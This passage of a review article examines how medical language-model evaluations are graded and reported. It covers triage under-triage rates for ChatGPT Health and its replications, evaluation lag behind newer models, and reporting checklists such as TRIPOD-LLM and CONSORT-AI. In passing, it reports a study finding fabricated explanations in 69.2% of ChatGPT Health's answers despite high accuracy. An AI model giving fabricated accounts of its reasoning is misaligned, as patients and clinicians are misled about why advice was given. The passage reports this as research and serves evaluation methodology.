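The free-text answers to the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results were very similar. They told him that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't check them.

The four-point scale has no level for same-day care. C allows a wait of up to two days, and D means going to the emergency room immediately. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose C. Of the 96 free-text verdicts on the four emergency vignettes, 48 were below D, and all 48 were a C for same-day advice.

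If the graders had counted same-day advice as D, the same answers would have produced an under-triage rate of 0% instead of 50%. But that rule would also count same-day advice as over-triage for every patient whose reference answer is C. It is therefore useful to report results under both rules, as Kopka and Feufel recommend for advice to seek care within a day.

The two graders' disagreements show the effect of grading most directly, because both graded the same answers. With the answer instructions removed, the under-triage rate on the four vignettes was 46% (11 of 24 answers) according to the first grader and 25% (6 of 24) according to the second. Most of this gap comes from the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results. The first grader judged that one of the six answers sent this patient to the emergency room, and the second judged that five did.

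The gap between 50% in free text and 21% with a letter is harder to interpret. In their discussion, Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the advice in the two formats as identical, but they also acknowledge that each format produced a separate response, so the advice may have differed. A model that writes "be seen today" may be giving less urgent advice than one that picks "go to the ER now", and a patient might well act differently on it. The experiment shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but not how much of the difference comes from grading alone.

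The conditions that the graders ignored could also matter to a patient. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers did. A patient who owns a glucose meter and follows the instructions might reach the emergency room within the hour, but one who remembers only "see a doctor today" might wait for an appointment.

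Doctors may also disagree about whether same-day care is safe for these patients. A physician on the replication team reviewed 23 of the models' answers and rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room, because the patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler. If C had been acceptable for both asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would have been 5 out of 32, or 16%.

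But this was one physician's opinion on a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. Three physicians had used published guidelines to set the original reference answers, and they agreed very closely. They had a strong argument for D in the asthma vignette with measurements, because raised carbon dioxide with low oxygen and poor airflow can mean that breathing is about to fail. The argument is weaker for the symptoms-only version, which omitted those measurements but kept D as the reference answer.

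### What the replication can't show about ChatGPT Health

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through the programming interface, not ChatGPT Health. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini with reasoning at the time, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the instructions and safeguards around it. The 17% and 52% figures describe different systems, so the first doesn't correct the second.

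The second study also used only the reference variant of each vignette, which describes a white man with no anchoring statement and no obstacle to care. On those four variants, ChatGPT Health chose a level below D once. The fair comparison with the six models' 17% is therefore 25%, not 52%, but four responses are far too few to distinguish 25% from 17%.

Leaving out the other variants could hide some failures. In a side test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without an anchoring statement but in only one of the eight that had it. ChatGPT Health didn't show this weakness on clear cases. Among those that needed care within two days, it under-triaged 17.9% without an anchoring statement and 13.4% with one.

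Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* by running all 960 original prompts on OpenEvidence, the product for clinicians. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. Both products received the same prompts with the same choice of letters, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's result.

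The overall accuracy figures don't show how the errors of OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health differed. OpenEvidence was right in 71.3% of the 449 clear cases for which it gave a recommendation, but it declined to choose a level in another 31. If those count as wrong, its accuracy is about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. The researchers note that the refusals need a separate assessment. OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, but it also told 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

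### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A model with a low emergency rate may fail to recognise emergencies, or it may recognise them but recommend the emergency room only when it rates an emergency as very likely. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. For each of the original cases, they asked several models for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation.

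Suppose that missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and that p is the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient to the emergency room is the better choice if p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If an unnecessary emergency room visit is as bad as a missed emergency, a model should recommend the emergency room when the probability of an emergency is above 50%. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%. Two models with the same probability estimates can therefore have very different under-triage rates if they use different thresholds.

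In this analysis, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency room. The newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies by default and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. GPT-5 mini's probability estimates separated emergencies from other cases well. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms.

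Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against unnecessary visits explains much of the under-triage. If so, OpenAI could have prevented many of the misses by changing the product's instructions. But the preference doesn't explain everything, because even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5 mini's estimates would predict. The main analysis also depends on the same four emergency vignettes, so it can't show how well these models recognise other emergencies.

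A low threshold for sending people to hospital can crowd emergency rooms and delay care for other patients. Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each emergency caught is a value judgment, which an under-triage rate alone does not reflect.

### Safety in a real conversation

None of these tests measured what happened to a patient, and most evidence on safety is indirect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health itself and found an accuracy of 84.6%, the highest in their comparison, but substantial fabrication in 69.2% of its explanations. The high accuracy doesn't contradict the original study, because a model can be accurate overall and still miss emergencies. They also confirmed that format effects vary by model, as a structured prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's accuracy by 20.5% and raised Mistral 7B's by 15.4%.

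Newer models still under-triage some serious breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates (8% to 22%) are well below 52%, but the cases and grading differed, so the gap doesn't measure improvement since January.

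Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a free-text answer is only the first step in a conversation. In their second study, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply. A reply reporting a high glucose reading might have led to clear emergency advice.

However, models don't reliably ask for more information when they should. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, revealed patients' information in stages and allowed "more information needed" as a correct answer. They gave 11 models a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so clearly, and the models often recommended care too early. A longer conversation could correct some triage errors but also add new ones.

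Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance so that every model can ask questions and receive the same facts. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field. The experiment can no longer settle the original dispute because the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy's team tested in January is no longer available, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

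## How old the tested models are by the time of publication

The study of ChatGPT Health came out in February 2026, a month after the product's launch, but few papers appear that quickly. By the time a typical medical paper on language models comes out, the developer of the newest model it tested has already released a newer one.

Evaluation lag is the time from the release of the newest model a study tests to the study's publication. Bean and colleagues, for example, had members of the public consult three models. OpenAI released the newest, GPT-4o, on May 13, 2024. The researchers finished collecting data on October 14, 2024, and their paper appeared in the February 2026 issue of *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation lag was therefore about 21 months, with five before testing ended and 16 after. During those 16 months, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

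Even the ChatGPT Health study had a longer lag than its dates suggest. The product was new, but it ran on GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI had released the GPT-5 family in August 2025, about six months before the study was published.

### Lag in months

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found 11,628 records on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They then used a program to search the titles and abstracts for model names. It found a name with a known release date in about half of the records, which gave 5,775 lags between a model's release and a paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

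Abstracts often name only a family of models, so the program assigned the family's latest release at the time of publication. One randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 names GPT-4. The last GPT-4 release in the researchers' table is GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, so the trial gets a lag of four quarters. The lag would be eight quarters if the trial used GPT-4o and thirteen if it used the original GPT-4. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose this lenient rule on purpose. When they assumed the earliest release instead, the mean lag grew about twice as fast.

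Other choices push the figure up. The program treats "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5, whose last release in the table dates from early 2023. A paper from mid-2026 that tested "ChatGPT" therefore gets a lag of thirteen quarters, even if a model from that spring gave the answers. The 2,070 records that name ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The table also contains no releases from 2026, and the records include reviews and commentaries, which mention models without testing them. The eighteen months is therefore a rough figure, with errors in both directions.

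Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, used a smaller sample of 1,845 publications but tried to establish which version each paper had tested, checking the full text where accessible. The publications compared general-purpose models with each other or with some standard, and about three quarters concern health. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 474 days at publication. The table also shows how often the developer had already released a successor (a later model in the same line).

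| Year | Publications | Median model age | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 365 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 654 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 996 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to November 28 | 732 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97.0% |

The figure for 2023 had to be low because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and a paper about it published in 2023 could have a lag of thirteen months at most. The same applies to the 1.33 quarters at the start of the PubMed series. The lag has grown since then partly because there are now old chatbots to write about.

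Since 2025 the median age of the tested models has levelled off, but the tenth of papers with the oldest models has kept testing older ones. The share of papers published after the tested model's successor was released has also kept rising, because developers release new models more often. A change in how Gabashvili found the papers could have distorted this trend, since nearly all those from 2023 and 2024 came from existing reviews and nearly all those from 2026 came from database searches. But the median also levels off among only the papers found through database searches, at 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

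A third count comes from *Publishing at the speed of a moving target*, an editorial by Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) in the *Journal of Endourology*. According to Gabashvili, they analysed 5,343 medical papers that named a generative AI model. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health papers in Gabashvili's own sample have the same median. The two samples probably share many papers, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend much on how the researchers dated the models.

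### A literature that never changed models

If a developer stops updating a family of models and researchers keep testing it, the mean lag rises even if the researchers work as fast as before. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how the lag would have changed if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, to find out how much of the rise came from aging model families.

In that imaginary literature, lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter. The rate is less than one because some of the families, such as Claude and Gemini, kept receiving new releases, which reset their age. The real lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by switching to newer families is

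1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%

with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. Without any switching, the mean lag in mid-2026 would have been 10.92 quarters, or nearly three years, rather than 6.08.

Researchers switched to newer models a great deal, but only a little over half as fast as was needed to keep the lag constant, so it rose from four months to eighteen. This comparison rules out both a loss of interest in new models and slower work as explanations for the rise.

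It may be unrealistic to expect a constant lag, though. Suppose that every team picks the newest model on the market and takes a year on average to publish. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, only the quickest papers would have appeared, so the mean lag would be short. It would then climb towards a year and stay there, even though no team had changed its behaviour. This effect probably accounts for some of the 44% that researchers failed to offset. The lag also grew, by 0.237 quarters per quarter, among papers that name only model families still receiving releases in 2024 or later, so old families don't fully explain the increase either.

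### Distance from the best available model

A lag in months doesn't measure how much models improved in the meantime, and it is the same for a cheap model and a flagship released on the same day. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore measured how far the tested models were from the best available one on a scale of general capability.

The scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for AI agents. Item response theory, a statistical method that testing companies also use for exams, estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only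 differences between scores are meaningful.

For each paper, the capability gap is

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. If a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model available, the gap would be 7.9 points. Within the same family and tier, scores rise by about 12 points per generation on average.

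The index can't be converted into medical accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are 12.63 points apart on it. In the four licensing exam studies that tested both models, their accuracy differed by 9 to 30 percentage points. On an exam where both models answered nearly every question correctly, their accuracy would be almost the same.

Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to screen and code papers from 2022 to April 2026 in medicine, law, programming, education and science. About a third of the 18,574 papers that qualified were medical. The median gap among the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points, somewhat less than a full model generation.

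The gap is meant to describe the day of the test, which would exclude any time the paper later spent in review. But most papers don't state when the test took place. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points |
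|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

A longer assumed delay implies an earlier test date, when the best model the team could have used instead was weaker. For journal papers, 180 days is probably too short, because that is about the usual time from submission to publication and leaves no time for grading the answers, analysing the results and writing the paper. Bean and colleagues' paper was published 16 months after data collection ended.

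The 746 papers that state a test date and could be scored have a median gap of only 3.52 points. This is close to the result for an assumed delay of a year, which fits the suspicion that 180 days is too short. But these papers may not be typical. Medical researchers state the date far more often than coding researchers do, and teams careful enough to state it may also take more care to pick a recent model. The 10.45-point figure covers the wider literature but relies on a guessed test date, so the typical gap at the time of testing probably lies between the two.

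The median gap also depends on how "ChatGPT" is counted when a paper gives no version. Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo and checked this assumption against 189 papers whose full text named the model. The real model was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them and equally far behind in the other 70, so the assumption can only make the gap look too large. If "ChatGPT" always meant the best model the product offered at the time, the median gap would be 2.21 points. That figure is too low, because many researchers used the free version or chose an older model. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" gives a median gap of 7.49 points.

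The gap is also growing, by 4.07 points a year in the main analysis and by 1.83 even assuming a one-year delay. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved by about 8.4 points a year, or two thirds as fast. This fits the PubMed result that researchers switch to newer models, but too slowly to keep up.

The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers from 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for 2025 and early 2026. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was the most commonly tested model, although GPT-4 was already available. By 2024 most researchers had moved to GPT-4, and few models were much better. Reasoning models then probably raised the frontier faster than researchers could follow. A straight line through these years hides the fall and rise, and extending it into 2027 would be risky.

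### The tier gap

Some teams test a cheap model while a better one from the same family is available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this tier gap in 4,014 papers. They counted a paper if the developer had released a higher-scoring model from the same family within 90 days of the tested one, and that model was already available. The median gap between the tested model and the best such alternative was 12.63 points.

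The median tier gap depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair consists of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which most people would call two generations rather than two tiers. They are included only because the index lists their release dates as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date lowers the median gap to 8.54 points. The median gap is zero on the capability scale of another organisation, Artificial Analysis.

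The method also counts only papers where a better sibling existed, so the gap is positive by definition. The gap gives an idea of how much a team loses by choosing the lower tier, but it can't show that researchers tend to choose it.

### Journals, preprints and trials

A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before peer review. If review caused most of the lag, preprints should contain much newer models than journal articles, and they do:

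| Measure | Preprints | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili: median model age at publication | 218 days | 504.5 days |
| Gabashvili: median model age at posting or submission | 218 days | 299 days |
| Gringras and Salahshoor: median capability gap | 2.91 points | 12.63 points |

The last row exaggerates the contrast, since it uses the same 180 days for both kinds of paper. Researchers often post a preprint soon after finishing the work, so 180 days is probably too long for preprints, which makes their gap look too small. For journal articles it is probably too short, which makes their gap look too large. (The preprints in that row are those on arXiv, where coding and science papers are more common than medical ones.)

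The middle row is more informative because it compares preprints and journal articles before any journal has started its review. The journal articles already test older models at that point. After adjusting for the year and for how the paper was found, Gabashvili puts the difference at 109 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 66 to 152. The difference disappeared in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model the paper tested, as expected, because the model and the year together largely determine the model's age. The comparison is between different papers, not between the preprint and journal versions of the same work.

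Randomised trials test older models than any other kind of experiment. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a median lag of seven quarters for trials and one quarter for preprints. After they adjusted for the date of publication, trials were 4.62 quarters behind the typical study. With a method based on means, the difference was only 1.57 quarters and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. It is fairly clear that trials test older models, but not how much older, which is to be expected with 58 trials that name a model.

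### What causes the lag

The tested models typically aged more before submission than during peer review and publication. In journal articles that give the date the journal received them, Gabashvili found that the newest model tested had a median age of 299 days at submission, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish. The newest model already had a successor at publication in 494 of the 538 articles with usable dates, and in 398 of those 494 (80.6%) the successor was already available at submission.

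Faster publication would help, but only partly. If every journal had published on the day it received the manuscript, the share of articles appearing after a successor model's release would have dropped from 92% (494 of 538) to 74% (398 of 538).

The division between time before and after submission is somewhat imprecise. Only about a third of the journal articles had a date of receipt, and that date applies only to the journal that accepted the paper. Many papers go to other journals first, so months of review at a journal that rejected them count as time before submission. Still, rejections would have to be very common and very slow to account for most of the 299 days.

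The cause of the lag before submission is harder to determine, because a team that starts with the newest model and takes a year can produce the same lag as one that picks an old model and finishes in a month. If slow work were the main cause, more demanding studies should have older models, but Gabashvili found little sign of this. Models in studies with human graders had a median age of 314.5 days at submission or posting, compared with 261 days for automated grading, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Complex evaluations had models about as old as basic ones. However, the kind of grading was known for only 40% of the papers, and just 60 of those used human graders alone. The confidence interval for the effect of human grading runs from models 21% younger to 69% older, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

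Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the age of the models tested in randomised trials depends more on which model is chosen than on how long the research takes. Of the 58 trials that name a model, 62% tested a family that had received no new release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. They reason that if the slowness of trials were the cause, trials would also lag behind other studies among families still receiving releases. In that group, trials were no further behind (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with a confidence interval of −0.50 to 0.55).

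One problem with this argument is that only 22 trials tested a model family that was still receiving releases. The researchers acknowledge that so few trials could reveal only a large difference.

The lenient dating rule can also understate how old a tested model was at publication. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and came out in the third quarter of 2025 gets a lag of one quarter, because GPT-4.1 had come out the quarter before. A preprint that tested GPT-4.1 itself that summer would get the same lag. The method could therefore hardly have detected a long lag in the 11 of 22 trials that name GPT-4.

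A model that is discontinued today may have been new when the trial began. If a team started a trial of ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was the obvious choice, and published in early 2025, the program would record a discontinued family and a lag of eight quarters. The trial would count as evidence of poor model choice, even though the model only became outdated while the team ran and published the trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that trials take one to two years from design to publication, which alone could produce much of the median lag of seven quarters.

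Slow work can't fully explain why the tested models are so old. If a trial of GPT-3.5 published in mid-2026 took two years, it started in mid-2024, when GPT-4 had already been available for more than a year. The capability gap is better evidence because it is measured on the day of the test, so later delays can't affect it. Among papers that state their test date, the gap was still 3.52 points. At least half of those teams tested no model as good as the best one available to them that day, though at least a quarter did test the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at 75 papers that mentioned "ChatGPT" in the abstract without specifying the model and had an estimated test date after GPT-4o's release. According to the full texts, 46 of them used an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o.

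Explanations for why researchers make these choices are mostly guesswork. Gringras and Salahshoor mention the cost of the best models and limited access to them, but did not measure either. A small budget explains the choice of a cheap model better than the choice of an old one, since developers regularly release new cheap models. Repeating the work may be the larger expense. If physicians have graded 500 answers when a new model comes out, testing it means asking them to grade 500 more. Hospitals may also need months to approve a model for use with patient records, and by then a newer one is available. Some teams presumably choose an older model to compare their results with earlier papers.

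Few researchers add a newer model to a paper once it is under review. In 11 of the 556 articles with a date of receipt (2%), the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript, probably because the researchers added it during revision. Journals do appear to allow this. For trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose designs that let a team switch to a newer model without starting again.

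On this evidence, review accounts for the smaller part of the lag, perhaps a third in a typical journal article. The rest comes from slow research and from teams choosing models that were already old, whether deliberately or not, but the share due to each is unknown. Separating these causes would require knowing when each team chose its model and when it ran the test.

### Whether an old model makes a result wrong

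People may keep using a model after its successor comes out. A hospital that has built and checked a tool around one version has good reason not to replace it every few months, so the relevant study for that hospital is one that tested the old version. Free users of ChatGPT also don't get the best available model. Gabashvili warns against judging a paper's quality by the age of the model it tested, since this would discourage researchers from replicating earlier work or testing older models on purpose.

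This defence works better for some products than for others. Paying ChatGPT users kept GPT-5.1 for only three months. If OpenAI retires other models as quickly, a chatbot model that is 14 months old at publication has probably disappeared from the product that patients use, even if programmers can still reach it or people run a downloaded copy. None of the four counts includes how many people were still using the tested models, so nobody knows how often the defence applies.

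A model's successor isn't necessarily better at the same task. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored lower than Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a result isn't less true because the tested model is behind the frontier. An accuracy figure for GPT-4o remains correct for GPT-4o, but only a new test can show whether it also holds for a later model.

If old, weak models were the reason for many negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have larger capability gaps than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a confidence interval of −0.79 to 0.20, so there was no such pattern. This comparison is between whole papers on different tasks, and a language model judged from the abstracts whether each conclusion was negative. It gives a reason not to assume that discouraging results come from outdated models, but it can't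 show whether any particular result does.

How quickly a result goes out of date probably depends on what it is about. ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate was out of date within months, because newer models caught nearly all of the same emergencies. The communication problems that Bean and colleagues found could easily outlast the three models they tested, because people's habits don't change with each release, although a better model might draw out more of the symptoms.

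## What reporting standards require and what studies disclose

Readers can work out why two accuracy figures differ only if both papers state what the researchers did. Reporting guidelines are meant to ensure this with checklists of what a paper should state about its methods and results. They don't prescribe how to do the study, and researchers have to follow them only when a journal or funder requires it.

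The two most relevant guidelines are TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in healthcare, and CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials of AI systems. TRIPOD-LLM covers most of the choices that affect an accuracy figure, though not reasoning mode or web search. But many published studies omit even basic details such as the test date.

### TRIPOD-LLM

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems. It extends TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for statistical models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome.

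The checklist is modular because studies of language models vary widely. Researchers first classify their study by design: building a new model, developing methods, testing an existing model, or testing a model as part of clinical work. They then identify the task, such as classification, long-form question answering, summarisation or conversation. A study can fall into several categories. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest apply only to certain designs or tasks.

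The team that asked about the 58-year-old man with the tight chest tested an existing model. If the model had to choose one of three levels of care, the task counts as classification, as multiple-choice questions do, and the team must explain how it defined the categories. If the model answered freely, the task is long-form question answering, and the team must include measures of the text's quality, such as accuracy, consistency and types of error.

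Every study must give the model's name, version and last date of training (item 6a). A team that tests a closed-source model, whose weights outsiders can't download, must also give the date it ran the model (item 7c). Readers need that date because developers can replace a model without changing its name.

Researchers must also state the dates of the oldest and newest text in their test data (5c). These dates and the last date of training help readers judge contamination. If every test question was written after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned the answers in training. Developers don't always publish their training dates, so researchers who use an existing model may state that the dates aren't available.

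Item 6c covers how the model generated its text, including prompt engineering, the consistency of outputs, and settings such as temperature, random seed and maximum length. Researchers must also describe how they designed and selected their prompts (9a) and what data they used to develop them (9b).

These items have two weaknesses. They require details of the prompting process but don't explicitly require the full text of the prompt, so a team could describe how it refined a prompt without publishing it. And item 6c doesn't apply to studies whose only design category is testing a model in clinical work. A hospital reporting on a tool its doctors use could therefore omit the temperature, although the items on prompt design would still apply.

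**Data.** Researchers must describe where their test data came from and why they chose them (5a), how the data are distributed (5b), and why they left any out (5e). For the invented triage study, these details should show that only 10 of the 100 cases were emergencies. Readers could then recalculate the accuracy for another mix of cases, but only if the paper also gave the accuracy at each level of urgency, which no item specifically requires.

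If grading involves judgment, the paper must report the graders' qualifications, instructions and relevant demographic information, and how well they agreed (7d). If people labelled the data, it must also report how many did so, what share of the data more than one person labelled, and what guidelines they followed (8a and 8b). The checklist has no item specifically on model graders. The closest is 8c, which covers the background of the annotators and the characteristics of any models involved in labelling.

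Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues designed TRIPOD-LLM as a living document that they can revise as the field changes. Their 2024 preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, sets out a plan for an expert panel to meet every three months and call extra reviews after major developments. The panel could therefore add an item on reasoning modes without starting a new guideline.

### CONSORT-AI

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI systems. Nearly all medical studies of language models fall outside this guideline because they test a model on exam questions or vignettes without randomising anyone.

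CONSORT-AI came out in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues drew up the first list of possible reporting items after searching a US trial registry in May 2019. They found 316 trials of AI, only seven of which had published results. Experts then voted on the items in two rounds of surveys and at a meeting, where an item needed 80% of the votes to be included.

The added items cover several matters that can change a trial's result:

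- **Algorithm version.** Researchers must state which version of the AI system they used.
- **Inputs.** They must give criteria for including input data as well as patients, and describe how they handled the inputs.
- **Human use.** They must describe the system's intended users, the instructions and skills those users need, and how people and the system interact.
- **Error analysis.** They must provide an analysis of cases in which the system performed badly. Researchers decide for themselves what counts as a performance error, preferably on the basis of earlier evidence.

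*Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of a system that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. Researchers testing the system must state its version and whether it changed during the trial. They must also describe how they acquired, selected and processed the X-rays, and what image quality they required. Without knowing the required quality, readers can't tell whether the system works only on perfect images.

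These requirements fit a system that takes an image and returns a diagnosis. With a chatbot, the input is whatever the patient types, and the answer also depends on the instructions around the patient's message. None of the 14 AI items mentions prompts, sampling settings or reasoning modes, so researchers who follow them literally could leave out the prompt. A strict editor could still require these details, because the general CONSORT checklist requires enough detail about a treatment for others to replicate it, including how and when the trial team administered it.

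Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, replaced the 2010 general checklist that CONSORT-AI was written to extend. They took suggestions from the researchers who led three existing extensions, on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, but don't list CONSORT-AI among them. There appears to be no revised CONSORT-AI yet, so researchers have to combine the 2025 checklist with additions written for the 2010 one.

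### When the other guidelines apply

Several other guidelines cover neighbouring kinds of study:

- **STARD-AI** (2025) is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition.
- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) is for early clinical tests of AI systems that support medical decisions.
- **CHART** (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice.
- **MI-CLEAR-LLM** (2024, updated in 2025) is for clinical studies of a language model's accuracy. It is narrower than the others and supplements them.
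- **VERSIO-AI** is a proposal by Gringras and Salahshoor for tests of AI capabilities in any field.

The categories overlap. The chest-pain team could reasonably use TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM for the same paper.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is the most specific about how researchers ran the model. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, explain that a product name isn't enough because a chat website that advertises "gpt-4o" could be running any of three releases, from May, August or November 2024, without showing the user which one. They recommend reporting the minor version if possible, and the exact date of access for any proprietary model.

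Park and colleagues also want the full text of representative prompts, in a form that readers can copy and run. A summary would hide differences in wording that can change a model's output. In one radiology study, asking a model to "determine" rather than "calculate" a category on a standard scale for liver images changed its output substantially.

Researchers must also state whether they asked all their questions in one chat. Within a chat, the model's answer to the fifth question depends partly on the first four questions and its answers to them. Through the programming interface, each question is independent of the earlier ones unless the researchers include the previous exchange. Two teams that ask the same model version the same questions could therefore get different results if only one of them opens a new chat for each question.

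If a team repeats its questions, it must explain how it combined the answers. Park and colleagues list averaging, taking a majority vote, and counting a question as correct if at least one attempt was right. The last rule is very lenient. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting it right at least once in ten attempts.

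VERSIO-AI has 13 items. Gringras and Salahshoor consider three essential for most papers: the exact model version, the scope of the capability claim, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate reporting all three would take about two sentences in the methods section. VERSIO-AI is still a draft open for comment, and they would prefer existing guidelines to absorb it.

### Which causes of disagreement the checklists cover

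The table matches the main causes of disagreement between accuracy figures to items in three of the guidelines. "Not named" means no item mentions the cause explicitly, although a broader item may cover it.

| Cause of disagreement | TRIPOD-LLM | CONSORT-AI | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version, last training date (6a) | Algorithm version | Name and version, ideally the minor version |
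| Changes under the same name | Date of the test, for closed-source models (7c) | Whether the version changed during the trial | Date of access, for proprietary models |
| Prompt | Prompt engineering, design and selection (6c, 9a, 9b) | Not named | Full text of representative prompts |
| Randomness | Settings and consistency of outputs (6c) | Not named | Settings, number of attempts, how answers were combined |
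| Reasoning mode | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Retrieval or web search | Not named | Not named | Method of adapting the model, including retrieval |
| Choice of test items | Sources, distribution, omissions (5a, 5b, 5e) | Criteria for patients and input data | Type, format and source of the data |
| Contamination | Dates of training and of test data (5c, 6a) | Not named | Any overlap with training data |
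| Grading | Definition of the outcome, graders, agreement (7c, 7d) | Error analysis | Not named |
| Human use | Intended users and required expertise (3b, 19d, 19f) | Instructions, skills, human–AI interaction | Not named |

The clearest gap in the three checklists is that none requires a study to state whether reasoning mode was on. Turning it on raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on one exam benchmark by 21 points. The settings listed in TRIPOD-LLM are only examples, though, so a careful team would probably report reasoning mode under that item.

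### A disagreement about what TRIPOD-LLM covers

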